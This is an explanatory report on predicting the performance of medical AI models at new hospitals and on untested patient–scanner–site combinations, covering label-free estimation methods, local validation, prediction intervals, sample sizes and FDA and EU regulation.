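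The estimate was closer to the true outside AUC than the home AUC was for most of the larger models, but it was sometimes further away for the age-and-sex models. The researchers chart these results but give no average error. Some estimates are missing because the software's checks found a possible lack of overlap. The researchers do not say how many are missing, so the benchmark results can't be used to tell how often valid weights are unavailable.

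Some pairs of databases would cause trouble because their patients differ so much in age. In one database of privately insured workers and their families, 0.7% of patients were 65 or over, compared with 97.2% in a database of retirees. Weighting the first database to match the retirees would give each older patient a weight of about 139. In the other direction, the retirees' database had essentially no patients under 20 to represent the 12.4% of the first database in that age group.

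In some cases where the age-and-sex estimate was worse than the home AUC, the larger model gave no estimate because its checks showed too little overlap. The age-and-sex version gave one only because age and sex describe patients too coarsely to reveal the problem.

Estimates of the Brier score, which measures the error in predicted probabilities, were very accurate for both designs. This is probably less impressive than it sounds, because for rare outcomes such as seizures, the Brier score depends mostly on how common the outcome is, which the site's statistics would normally include. El-Hay and colleagues recommend the method for comparing candidate models and ruling out poor ones early, and expect that a real external validation will still be needed.

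### Estimates from the model's confidence

Most image models give a confidence with each answer, and developers can use it to estimate accuracy without labels. The simplest estimate is the average confidence, so a model that is 85% confident on average should be right 85% of the time. However, neural networks are often overconfident, and more so on unfamiliar data.

Garg and colleagues proposed a correction called *average thresholded confidence*. Suppose a model is right on 90% of labelled cases at its home hospital. The developer finds the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceed, say 0.7. If only 82% of unlabelled cases at a new hospital exceed 0.7, the predicted accuracy there is 82%. In tests on everyday images and text, these predictions were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. Majumdar and colleagues used the same idea to predict how often their robot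 would fail.

These methods need no weights, so they produce a performance estimate even for an untested combination. They assume that the same threshold works in the new setting, rather than assuming overlap. Garg and colleagues found that the threshold often worked in their experiments, but they also proved that no method can work for every kind of shift.

In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) tested confidence-based estimates of performance on three large public collections of chest X-rays. They trained models on each collection to detect fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung, then estimated their performance on all three collections. Accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.007 on new images from the collection a model was trained on and about 0.05 on images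 from the other two. An error of 0.05 is large for this purpose, because the pneumonia models of Zech and colleagues lost 0.055 to 0.085 of AUC when used at a different hospital. AUC and accuracy are different measures, but the estimates may be too rough to detect many real declines.

The researchers also added white bars to some X-rays to create a shortcut. In 80% of the training images, the bars were present if the patient had fluid and absent if not. They then tested a model on sets with more and more exceptions to this pattern. As the model's performance fell, the estimates fell too little, so they were too optimistic about pairings that had been rare in training. These pairings combined a diagnosis with a mark on the image, rather than two conditions of use, and the model had seen some examples of them in training. Still, a model that relies on a shortcut can also be confidently wrong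 about an untested combination.

All the methods estimated some measures badly when the disease became more or less common. Those with one threshold for all cases estimated sensitivity and specificity well but not the share of alerts that were correct. Those with separate thresholds for positive and negative answers estimated that share well but not sensitivity and specificity. To choose the right method, a hospital would need to know whether prevalence had changed, which it cannot tell from confidence scores alone.

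Sensitivity is particularly hard to estimate. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes MOVAL, a tool that adjusts a model's confidence separately for each class it predicts, so that a common class does not dominate. Averaged across several versions of this adjustment and three classification tasks, it reduced the error in estimated accuracy from 6.6 to 5.8 percentage points and the error in estimated sensitivity from 20.4 to 15.0 points. Two of the tasks used everyday images with artificial corruptions and one used images of skin lesions, so these averages may not hold in a hospital. But it is plausible that sensitivity is also harder to estimate than accuracy in medicine, where sick patients are usually a small minority.

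MOVAL also works for models that outline structures in an image. One test used brain scans of stroke patients, with 88 cases from one scanner for training and validation and 565 from 12 other scanners for testing. Across all the outlining tasks, which also included many artificial changes to the images, MOVAL at least halved the estimation error of earlier methods. This is good evidence that a model's confidence can reveal the effect of a new scanner, although the tests do not isolate the effect of combining a new scanner with a new type of patient.

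### Performance at home and elsewhere

Developers may also hope to predict performance elsewhere from performance at home. When researchers train many models on the same data, those that do best at home usually do best in a new setting too. A 2021 study by John Miller and others called this *accuracy on the line*, because the points fall near a straight line when each model's accuracy at home is plotted against its accuracy elsewhere on a suitable scale:

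Φ⁻¹(accuracy at home) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy elsewhere)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage to a position on the normal curve, and *a* is a constant for that pair of settings. A hospital that knew *a* could calculate a new model's accuracy there from the developer's test. Finding *a* ordinarily takes labelled cases from the new setting, but a hospital can use the pattern more simply by choosing the model with the best home results.

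Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that the relation between accuracy at the training sites and accuracy at a new site can reverse for most of the new site's images. They trained 1,800 models on four public collections to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays, then tested them on 71,433 images from MIMIC-CXR, a Boston collection. Across all the Boston images, the models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy at the training sites. But in a subset of 55,000 of those images, or 77%, the correlation was −0.60, so models that were more accurate at the training sites tended to be less accurate on that subset.

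The overall correlation can be positive because gains in accuracy on the other 23% of images can outweigh losses on the subset. For example, suppose one model is right on 82% of the subset and 50% of the rest, and a second model with better home results is right on 80% and 70%. The second model is less accurate on the subset, which contains about three quarters of the images, but its overall accuracy is about 78%, compared with 75% for the first.

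The researchers found the subset by searching for images that would make the correlation as negative as possible, so a reversal in those images is not surprising in itself. Several checks suggest that the search alone does not explain it. They used one group of models to choose the images and another to measure the correlation, and the reversal persisted when the two groups had different kinds of architecture. Randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero. Similar reversals appeared in microscope slides of tumours, in about 25% of the slides from one hospital and 40% from another.

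A negative correlation also doesn't show how large the losses are. In MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The correlations don't support a claim that strong, because accuracy in a subset can fall slightly as home results improve without the top model being the worst there.

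Another of the study's results is a bigger problem for predicting failure from unlabelled data. Salaudeen and colleagues tried to find the subsets by choosing the images least like the training images, as measured by a general-purpose image model. This never uncovered the reversals and sometimes strengthened the positive correlation. The failures depended on how features were linked to diagnoses, and an image can look ordinary even when that link is misleading.

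A hospital could instead try to rank models on its own unlabelled images. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) does this for chest X-ray models, using a measure of how cleanly each model separates the images into classes. Ranking models is easier than predicting their error rates, which the study describes as an open problem.

### When the link between input and label changes

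No amount of unlabelled data can reveal a change in the link between input and label, and the argument takes two lines:

1. Two hospitals can have identical inputs but different labels for them, so a program can have different error rates at the two.
2. A method that uses only the inputs must give both hospitals the same estimate, so it is wrong for at least one of them.

In the sepsis study by Dutta and colleagues, the AUC changed with the definition of sepsis, even though the patients and scores stayed the same.

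Garg and colleagues show with a mathematical example that even a visible change in the inputs can have more than one explanation. In a medical version, a program might flag every X-ray with a cloudy patch. At its home hospital, 20% of patients have pneumonia, and the patch appears in 80% of the sick patients and 10% of the healthy ones, or 24% of all patients. At a new hospital, the patch appears in 45% of patients. A patch may be as strong a sign of pneumonia as before, but more common. Alternatively, pneumonia may be more common, with the patch still appearing in 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones.

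| | The patch means the same as before | Sick and healthy patients look the same as before |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 33% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 91% | 80% |
| Specificity | 78% | 90% |
| Error rate | 18% | 15% |

The unlabelled images are identical in the two columns, but the program misses 9% of pneumonia cases in one and 20% in the other.

According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), most methods for estimating performance without labels assume that the link is unchanged, and researchers have mainly studied these methods under strong assumptions about where a change comes from. The paper considers what happens when the population and the quality of the data change together. A new scanner at a new hospital can easily cause both changes.

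Defenders of these methods reply that there are often good reasons to expect the link to stay the same. A tumour has the same biology in two hospitals, and differences in how hospitals define a disease are usually written down, so developers can ask about them. This argument is most convincing when only the mix of patients changes, and less convincing for devices. If a new scanner adds a faint haze to healthy lungs, a cloudy patch becomes a weaker sign of pneumonia, even though nobody's diagnosis has changed.

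*Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) showed that errors can also sometimes be estimated after the link has changed, if certain sources of information remain independent of each other once the true label is known. For example, suppose an X-ray program and a blood test are each right with probability a, whether or not the patient is sick, and their errors are unrelated. They agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². If they agree on 82% of patients, and each is right more often than not, both must be right 90% of the time, which can be calculated without knowing which patients are sick. In practice, early disease may be hard for both to detect, so they would agree on many wrong answers and the estimated accuracy would be too high.

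If the link between inputs and disease changes only slightly, accuracy also changes only slightly. If the chance of disease changes by at most 3 percentage points for any kind of input, the program's chance of being wrong about that input also changes by at most 3 points. A predicted accuracy of 88% then means a true accuracy between 85% and 91%, provided the rest of the prediction is right.

When a disease is rare, a small rise in the chance of disease among unflagged patients can greatly reduce sensitivity. Consider a program that flags 2% of patients, half of whom are sick, while 0.1% of the patients it does not flag are sick. Its sensitivity is 91%. If the chance of disease among unflagged patients rises by one percentage point, accuracy falls by about one point but sensitivity falls to 48%. A developer who relied on a limit on how much this chance can change would have to justify a very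 small limit, most directly by checking labelled cases at the new hospital.

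## The case for checking the system at each site and over time

A hospital with enough labelled cases of its own can compare the program's answers with the diagnoses, without assuming that the link between inputs and disease is the same there as elsewhere. Some researchers conclude that predicting performance at new sites is the wrong aim for clinical AI, and that each hospital should test a model where it will use it.

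### Recurring local validation

*External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) sets out a procedure for checking a model at each site and over time. A hospital first runs the model on past patients whose diagnoses it knows. It then runs the model in *silent mode*, recording the output for current patients without showing it to clinicians, and later compares the output with their eventual diagnoses. The hospital can also use these cases to tune the model. Once the model is in use, staff repeat the test at intervals. Technology companies already monitor and retrain their models in much the same way.

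Youssef and colleagues argue that success on a few outside datasets is weak evidence of how a model will perform at the next hospital. Researchers often choose those datasets because they are available, while companies sell the model to hospitals with very different patients. The problem is worse when a model uses *operational inputs*, which describe how a hospital delivers care rather than the patient's biology. Youssef and colleagues would question how a model for predicting readmission could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

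In *All models are local* (2023), a longer version of the proposal, Youssef and colleagues argue that a hospital should not skip the local test because the model worked on a similar population, since nobody has a validated measure of how similar two populations are. Two hospitals with similar patients can also have different equipment and workflows, so a match on patient group does not rule out an untested combination of patient, device and site.

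The proposal is an argument rather than an experiment, and it gives no number of cases needed for a local test. Youssef and colleagues say that even small amounts of local data can help tune a model. They cite researchers who used data from the first weeks of the pandemic to adapt a model of general deterioration to COVID-19 patients. But a hospital that tunes a model on its silent-mode cases needs further cases to test the tuned model, since models usually do better on cases they were tuned on.

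### Why clinical models may fail to transport

Researchers say a model fails to *transport* when it works at one site but not another. The problem is much older than deep learning. In 1961, Homer Warner built a diagnosis program based on probabilities, and it failed when other researchers tried it on outside data.

Some failures come from avoidable mistakes, such as training on information that would not be available when the system is used, or overlooking that two hospitals use different codes for the same blood test. Others come from the way hospitals produce data, so even a careful developer should expect them. Medical records show disease only indirectly, through the tests staff choose to order, when they order them, and the machines that make the measurements. A model trained on the records learns these local patterns along with the biology.

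Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis. The first orders a lactate blood test only when doctors suspect sepsis, which they do for 40 of the patients with sepsis and 60 of the others. The second orders the test for everyone. The table shows how a model that relies only on whether staff ordered the test performs at each hospital.

| | Test ordered on suspicion | Test ordered for everyone |
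|---|---|---|
| Patients tested | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of tested patients with sepsis | 40% | 5% |
| AUC of the model | 0.87 | 0.50 |

The patients are equally sick in both hospitals, but the model is useful in one and worthless in the other.

Real models can get much of their accuracy from this kind of information. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites models that used only administrative data and records of staff activity from about 42.9 million hospital stays, and came close to the published results of models that used full medical records. The paper also reports that the first Epic sepsis model had an AUC of 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Excluding predictions made after the first sign that doctors were planning treatment lowered the AUC to 0.47, which is worse than guessing.

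Performance fell much less for the second version of the Epic model. The range of its AUCs across sites was only 0.02 lower when the evaluation stopped at the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. A model can therefore avoid depending heavily on doctors' suspicions, at least in this case.

Image models can also depend on local habits. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe a model that predicted hip fractures from X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients of similar age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls, the AUC was 0.67. When they also matched on scanner model, scanner maker and order urgency, it was 0.52. Much of the model's success apparently came from the circumstances in which hospitals took the X-rays. Such a model could fail if a hospital began sending emergency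 patients to a different one of its existing scanners, even though the patients, the scanner and the site would all be familiar.

Nearly all recorded data depend to some extent on local habits, so removing every input that does would discard much of what makes a model accurate. Developers could instead separate the part of the model that processes local data from the part that assesses disease, and retrain only the first part at each site. This worked for the retinal system of De Fauw and colleagues. Its referral error rate rose from 5.5% to 46% on a new type of scanner, then fell to 3% after they retrained the first part.

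Supporters of the transport argument know of no experiment that measures how many failures come from local habits and how many from avoidable mistakes. Failure is also not universal, since EAGLE's AUC hardly changed across three makes of slide scanner. Expecting failure is a sensible default for models that read medical records, because staff decisions shape most of their inputs. It is less convincing for image models, though the hip fracture model shows that they can fail too.

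### Why one successful test is not enough

Van Calster and colleagues think nobody should call a model "validated" without saying where and when. Patients and measurements differ between hospitals and change over time, so a single external validation shows only how the model performed in one place and period. They recommend a local study before a hospital uses a model, and monitoring afterwards.

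Unlike Youssef and colleagues, they also want more external validation, at many sites, to learn how much performance varies. Their position is stronger for untested combinations, because a hospital that has just bought a scanner has no labelled cases from it, so the only evidence it can have on the first day is other hospitals' results.

EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, shows why the checks must continue. Researchers followed its predictions for 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the model predicted a death rate of 5.6% and the actual rate was 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6% and the actual rate was 2.8%. Its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would not have noticed that the predicted death rate had risen from 1.4 to 2.7 times the actual rate.

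Monitoring becomes harder if the model works. When an alert leads doctors to prevent a complication, the alert looks like a false alarm. Van Calster and colleagues point out that nobody can observe what would have happened without the treatment. This problem affects models that predict future events more than programs that detect a disease already present.

### Predicting the range of results at a new site

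Developers with data from several hospitals can estimate how much results will vary at new ones. In *leave-one-site-out validation*, also known as internal–external cross-validation, they train a model on all the hospitals except one, test it on that one, and repeat until each hospital has been left out once. If they split the patients at random instead, every hospital would supply both training and test cases, so the model could learn patterns specific to those hospitals and score better than it would at a new one.

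With ten hospitals, this procedure gives ten AUCs from ten slightly different models. Developers usually train the final model on data from all ten hospitals, so the results only approximate its performance. They can avoid this complication by testing one finished model at ten hospitals that supplied no training data.

The results can then give a *prediction interval*, a range that should contain the result at a new site 95% of the time. If each site's AUC is measured precisely, a simple formula is

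mean ± t × √(s² + s²/k)

Here s is the standard deviation between sites, k is the number of sites, and t is a multiplier from the t distribution that is larger when there are fewer sites. With a mean AUC of 0.80 over ten sites and a standard deviation of 0.05, t is 2.26 and the interval is

0.80 ± 2.26 × √(0.0025 + 0.00025) = 0.80 ± 0.12, or 0.68 to 0.92.

The 95% confidence interval for the mean across all sites is much narrower, from 0.76 to 0.84, so a hospital that used it to predict its own result would be far too confident.

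Testing more sites narrows the prediction interval only up to a point, because the differences between sites remain.

| Sites tested | 95% prediction interval (mean 0.80, standard deviation 0.05) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.55 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.68 to 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.70 to 0.90 |

Among FDA summaries that gave the number of test sites, Lin and colleagues found a median of four. Testing at four sites would leave a new hospital with almost no idea of what AUC to expect, even if sites varied no more than in this example.

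Published intervals are also wide. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19. Researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its average AUC was 0.77, with a prediction interval of 0.63 to 0.87. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths averaged 0.65, with a prediction interval of 0.23 to 1.89. In a new hospital, the model might therefore predict anywhere from about half to four times the actual number of deaths.

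For the second Epic sepsis model, a rough calculation from the AUCs at the four health systems gives a prediction interval of 0.62 to 0.97 for the AUC at another health system. The calculation uses the log-odds scale to keep the limits below 1. The AUC of 0.89 at Mass General Brigham falls inside this interval, but the interval is wide enough to include almost any plausible result.

A prediction interval is reliable only if the new site resembles a random draw from the same population as the tested sites, which is often not the case. In a study of ovarian cancer models at 17 centres, AUCs ranged across the models from 0.90 to 0.95 at specialist cancer centres and from 0.85 to 0.93 at other centres. An interval calculated only from cancer centres would be too optimistic for a general hospital.

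The assumption is even less safe for an untested combination. If none of the ten tested hospitals used a certain scanner, the spread between them contains no information about that scanner's effect. The interval is also for a hospital's overall AUC, so results for older patients on one scanner could fall well outside it.

### How many local cases a check needs

Suppose a program should have a sensitivity of 90%, and a hospital wants an 80% chance of noticing if the true figure there is 80%. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of sick patients it needs is about

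[(1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 86

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Van Calster and colleagues quote a stricter rule of thumb for external validation, that the smaller outcome group should have at least 100 to 200 patients.

How long a site must wait to collect cases of a disease depends on how common the disease is. Aidoc's FDA file implies a rate of one lung clot in 38 scans. At that rate, a small hospital that performs 1,000 such scans a year would see about 26 clots.

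| True sensitivity at the hospital | Sick patients needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 316 | 12 years |
| 80% | 86 | 3 years 3 months |
| 70% | 24 | 11 months |
| 60% | 12 | under 6 months |

Local checks can thus find a severe failure fairly quickly, but a moderate one could go undetected for years. Testing more often does not solve this, and it produces false alarms. If the hospital ran a separate test each quarter with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm over three years.

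A hospital with several years of stored scans can avoid the wait by testing the program on them before buying it. This works for a new program on an old scanner. A new scanner has no stored scans, so the hospital has to wait in exactly the situation where the combination is untested.

The hospital also needs reliable diagnoses, including for patients the program did not flag, and these can be hard to get. When seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia on 100 chest X-rays, half of which a model had flagged, all seven agreed on only 52. Some of a program's apparent errors in a local test may be errors in the diagnoses used to check it.

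### What regulators ask for

Regulators in the United States and the European Union ask for evidence on different patients and settings, but neither specifically asks for results by combination.

FDA's January 2025 draft guidance for companies that want to sell AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends reporting results separately by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease traits, test site and equipment, among other factors. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation, and that test data should generally come from sites that did not supply development data. A subgroup needs enough patients for a statistically powered result only if the company makes a specific claim about it; otherwise, FDA asks for "reasonable numbers" of patients.

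The draft nearly addresses the problem of combinations in one passage, which warns that models can learn false associations when different patient groups come from different sites. But a company could follow the subgroup recommendations by reporting one table for age, another for equipment and a third for site, much as DeepHealth did for its mammography program.

In its guidance, FDA says manufacturers should generally have a plan to monitor a device after sale, but it does not usually require them to submit one under the 510(k) route, which is for devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It may require a plan for new types of device or those that need full premarket approval. The guidance is for manufacturers and FDA staff, so it places no duty on hospitals to test a device locally.

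The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, and it will not be legally binding even when final. FDA put it on a lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has now made it a top priority for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. FDA has already finalised a separate guide, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), on changes to AI devices that a company describes in advance. That guide could make it easier to tune a device to each hospital without a new application every time.

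The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, but they do not apply yet. The Council approved changes to the Act in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). These postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in one annex and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). The original Act counted medical devices among those products, so the later date is the relevant one for most diagnostic AI. Wery's *IA : que prévoit l'accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?* (2026) also lists the removal of double regulation among the changes, so medical device law may end up covering some of the duties instead.

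As adopted in 2024, the Act requires training and test data for high-risk systems to be sufficiently representative of the people concerned and to reflect the setting of use. It also requires providers to monitor their systems after sale. A regulator could argue that test data are not representative if they include no cases from a common patient group on a common scanner. But the Act does not specify how finely a company must divide its data, and most of the technical standards that might do so are unfinished. By October 2026, only one standard, on quality management, had been published.

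### Late warnings and rare combinations

Critics object that a hospital relying on local checks may find a failure only after it has harmed patients. In the example of the small hospital, a program with a sensitivity of 80% would miss about 17 of the 86 clots, compared with about nine at 90%. If a rare combination accounted for 2% of the hospital's patients, there would be about one clot in that group every two years, so the hospital would need more than 20 years to detect even a fall in sensitivity to 60%.

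Silent mode is the main reply to the first objection, because a doctor who never sees the program's output cannot be misled when it misses a clot. Whenever a hospital installed a new scanner, it could return the program to silent mode for that scanner and keep using it normally on the old ones. Patients on the new scanner would go without the program's help in the meantime, which would be a loss if the program worked well there.

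Hospitals can address the second objection by pooling their results. If 100 hospitals of this size did so, they would together see about 53 clots a year in the rare combination. They could expect to detect a fall to 60% within three months and a fall to 80% in about 20 months. They would need to agree on how to define the patient group and label the cases.

Pooling also requires some of the extrapolation that local validation was meant to avoid, because the hospitals would be assuming that the program performs similarly on those patients and that scanner at all 100 sites. If the program failed at only five of them, the pooled result would barely change.

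Hospitals cannot watch every combination closely, so they have to choose which new ones to keep in silent mode the longest. Predictions based on the separate effects of patient, device and site, or on reweighting the tested cases to match a hospital's patients, could guide that choice even if they are too uncertain to justify using the program without a check.

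## When tested combinations can determine an untested one

Small samples can make predictions from separate effects wrong, but larger samples would not remove all the doubt. Suppose a developer had unlimited labelled cases from every tested combination and none from the untested one. In the earlier worked example, a program's sensitivity was 92% under reference conditions, 86% on a new scanner and 84% in a certain patient group. Unlimited cases would make these three figures exact. The sensitivity for that patient group on the new scanner could still be anything from 0% to 100%, because even a program that missed every cancer in that combination could have produced the same figures.

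Assuming a limit on the interaction narrows the range. If the interaction is at most g percentage points in either direction, the untested combination's sensitivity is within g points of the additive prediction, 86 + 84 − 92 = 78%.

| Assumption | Possible sensitivity in the untested combination |
|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% |
| Interaction of at most 15 points | 63% to 93% |
| Interaction of at most 5 points | 73% to 83% |
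| Effects add exactly | 78% |

More cases from the tested combinations would not narrow any of these ranges. A hospital that required a sensitivity of at least 75% would need a reason beyond the three tested figures to believe that the interaction lowers sensitivity by no more than 3 points. Knowing that the new scanner does not improve detection in this patient group would cap the sensitivity at 84% and narrow the range for a 15-point interaction to between 63% and 84%. All these limits assume that effects add, and limiting the interaction on another scale would give a different range.

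The same gap exists for programs that predict the effects of a robot's actions. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) points out that two such programs can make the same predictions on all the training data but different predictions for new pairings of familiar situations and actions.

### Linked combinations

When factors have more than two levels, additivity fixes some empty combinations and leaves others open. To find out which, write each combination as an *indicator vector*, a list with a 1 for each level it contains and a 0 for each level it does not. With the order "reference patients, patient group, old scanner, new scanner", the empty combination in the example is (0, 1, 0, 1), and

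(0, 1, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0, 1) + (0, 1, 1, 0) − (1, 0, 1, 0)

The vectors on the right stand for the three tested combinations, which have sensitivities of 86%, 84% and 92%. Adding and subtracting these sensitivities in the same way gives 78% for the untested combination. In general, if effects add, the tested combinations determine the sensitivity of an untested one exactly when its indicator vector is a linear combination of theirs.

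For two factors, a tester can check this by eye. The tester draws a table with patient groups as rows and scanners as columns, and marks the tested cells. Starting at a marked cell in the empty cell's row, the tester moves between marked cells, always along a row or a column. If this path can reach the empty cell's column, additivity determines the empty cell's value.

Longer paths give less reliable predictions. The shortest path uses three tested results and the next shortest uses five, and each result adds sampling error. The possible error from interactions also grows. If the interaction in any block of two rows and two columns is at most 5 points, interactions can make a prediction from three results wrong by up to 5 points and a prediction from five results wrong by up to 10.

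### Scanners tied to hospitals

The path breaks when each hospital owns a single scanner model. Here are the sensitivities in a made-up case:

| | Scanner A | Scanner B | Scanner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 90% | not tested | not tested |
| Hospital 2 | not tested | 84% | not tested |
| Hospital 3 | not tested | not tested | 87% |

Hospital 1 is thinking of buying scanner B. If the scanner explains the whole difference between Hospitals 1 and 2, the program's sensitivity at Hospital 1 will fall to 84%. If Hospital 2's patients explain it, sensitivity will stay at 90%. If Hospital 2's cases are easier and raise sensitivity by 4 points, scanner B must lower it by 10, and sensitivity will fall to 80%. All three explanations fit the table, and a million more cases from each hospital's current scanner would not show which is right.

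A hospital with two scanners can separate some of these effects. If Hospital 3 also had scanner B and the program detected 82% of cancers on it, scanner B would be 5 percentage points worse than scanner C. This would not settle the question for Hospital 1, because nobody has compared scanner A with scanner B or C at the same hospital. Testing scanner A at Hospital 2 or 3 would provide the missing comparison.

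The same problem can arise inside one hospital, as with the X-ray machines in Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department. The Copenhagen MRI study and the EAGLE study each compared several scanners on cases from a single site, so they could separate the scanner's effect from the site's. Once one site has tested every scanner, any other site needs to test only one of them.

If 20 sites each owned one of six scanner models, they would form six separate blocks, and testing five more site-scanner pairs could link them all. One site with all six models could supply those five pairs.

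Additivity allows some predictions even when the effects of scanner and hospital can't be separated. Suppose Hospital 1 has tested the program on both younger and older patients, but Hospital 2 has tested it only on younger ones. We can predict the program's sensitivity for older patients at Hospital 2 by applying the age gap from Hospital 1 to Hospital 2's result for younger patients. Hospital 2 uses the same scanner for both age groups, so the prediction doesn't require knowing how much of the difference between the hospitals comes from the scanner.

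### The same condition in training

Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) arrived at the same condition in *Compositional Risk Minimization* while trying to train classifiers that work on combinations absent from their training data. One of their examples uses photographs of waterbirds and landbirds against backgrounds of water or land. If the training photographs include no waterbirds on land, an ordinary classifier can learn to treat a land background as a sign of a landbird.

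Their method assumes that the logarithm of an image's probability is a sum of separate terms:

log p(image | bird, background) = −E₁(image, bird) − E₂(image, background) − constant

Each E can be almost any function of the image, and the constant depends on the combination. Additivity here is an assumption about images, and a program's sensitivity need not be additive even when the assumption holds. Mahajan and colleagues proved that, under this assumption, a model that fits the training combinations perfectly is also right for every combination whose indicator vector is a linear combination of the training combinations' vectors. They also proved that the training data cannot determine any combination outside this set.

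The set of covered combinations grows quickly as the training data become more varied. For m factors with d levels each, where d is large, training on 2c(md + d log d) randomly chosen combinations is enough to cover all the others with probability above 1 − 1/c. With five factors of 20 levels each and c = 20, the formula gives about 6,400 of the 3.2 million combinations.

To test the method, the researchers removed one group at a time from the training data and measured accuracy in the group where the classifier did worst. The figures below are these accuracies averaged over the choice of removed group.

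| Data | Ordinary training, all groups | Ordinary training, one group removed | New method, all groups | New method, one group removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and backgrounds | 62% | 43% | 86% | 79% |
| Celebrity faces | 52% | 39% | 89% | 82% |
| Pairs of sentences | 68% | 8% | 75% | 59% |

When a group was missing, the new method did much better than ordinary training but still lost 7 to 16 points. In theory, the remaining groups were enough to determine the missing one. But real images and sentences probably fit the assumption only roughly, and the proof requires a perfect fit to the training groups, which is impossible with limited data.

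### Borrowing an interaction from other hospitals

Additivity rules out interactions. *Synthetic Combinations* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Vijaykumar, 2023) allows them if the same patterns recur. Its units are patients or customers, for example, each observed under several combinations of treatments or products, but they could also be hospitals. In this invented example, Hospitals A and B have tested all four combinations and Hospital C has tested three.

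| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference conditions | 92% | 90% | 91% |
| New scanner | 86% | 88% | 87% |
| Older patients | 84% | 86% | 85% |
| Older patients on the new scanner | 70% | 84% | not tested |

Hospital C's three results are all halfway between those of Hospitals A and B. If the fourth result is also halfway between theirs, it is 77%. Adding Hospital C's own effects would give 81%, because that calculation leaves out the 8-point interaction at Hospital A.

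Two assumptions make this work on a larger scale. The first, *low rank*, is that every hospital's results are a weighted mixture of a few underlying patterns. The second, *sparsity*, is that only a few effects and interactions at each hospital differ from zero. The method begins with "donor" hospitals that have tested a varied set of combinations. A lasso regression estimates each donor's effects and interactions, which are used to predict results for the combinations that donor has not tested. For every other hospital, a second regression finds the mixture of donors that best matches the hospital's results. The same mixture of the donors' completed results then fills the hospital's gaps.

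Using both assumptions greatly reduces the amount of data needed. For N hospitals, p yes-or-no conditions and at most s nonzero effects per hospital, the number of results needed for separate lasso regressions grows as N × s²p. For the combined method, it grows as N + s²p, multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of patterns. With 100 hospitals, ten conditions and five nonzero effects per hospital, these expressions come to 25,000 and 350. The actual reduction would be smaller, because these figures leave out that factor and some others.

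The method predicted people's ratings of sets of films better than either separate lasso regressions or a method that relied only on similarities between people. But if Hospital C had an interaction that neither donor shared, its three tested results could look exactly the same and the prediction would be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues recommend making no prediction for a unit when the mixture of donors matches its held-out results poorly. That check can catch many bad matches, but not a difference that appears only in the untested combination.

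### More differences than sites

Hospitals differ in more than their scanners, and the number of tested sites limits how many of these differences a developer can separate. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026) studied this problem in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, using seven experiments on small loans, each in a different country. They tried to predict the effect of access to credit on household revenue in one country from the experiments in the other six.

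They described each country by nine terms: how lenders promoted the loans, the interest rate, the loan size, and the squares and pairwise interactions of these three. Six countries provide only five independent comparisons, so at least four combinations of the nine effects remain unknown however many households take part. Without further assumptions, the six experiments determine the result in a new country only if its list of nine terms is a weighted combination of the six countries' lists, with weights that sum to 1. Four test sites, the median Lin and colleagues found in FDA summaries, would give only three comparisons to cover every difference in equipment, staffing, workflow and labelling.

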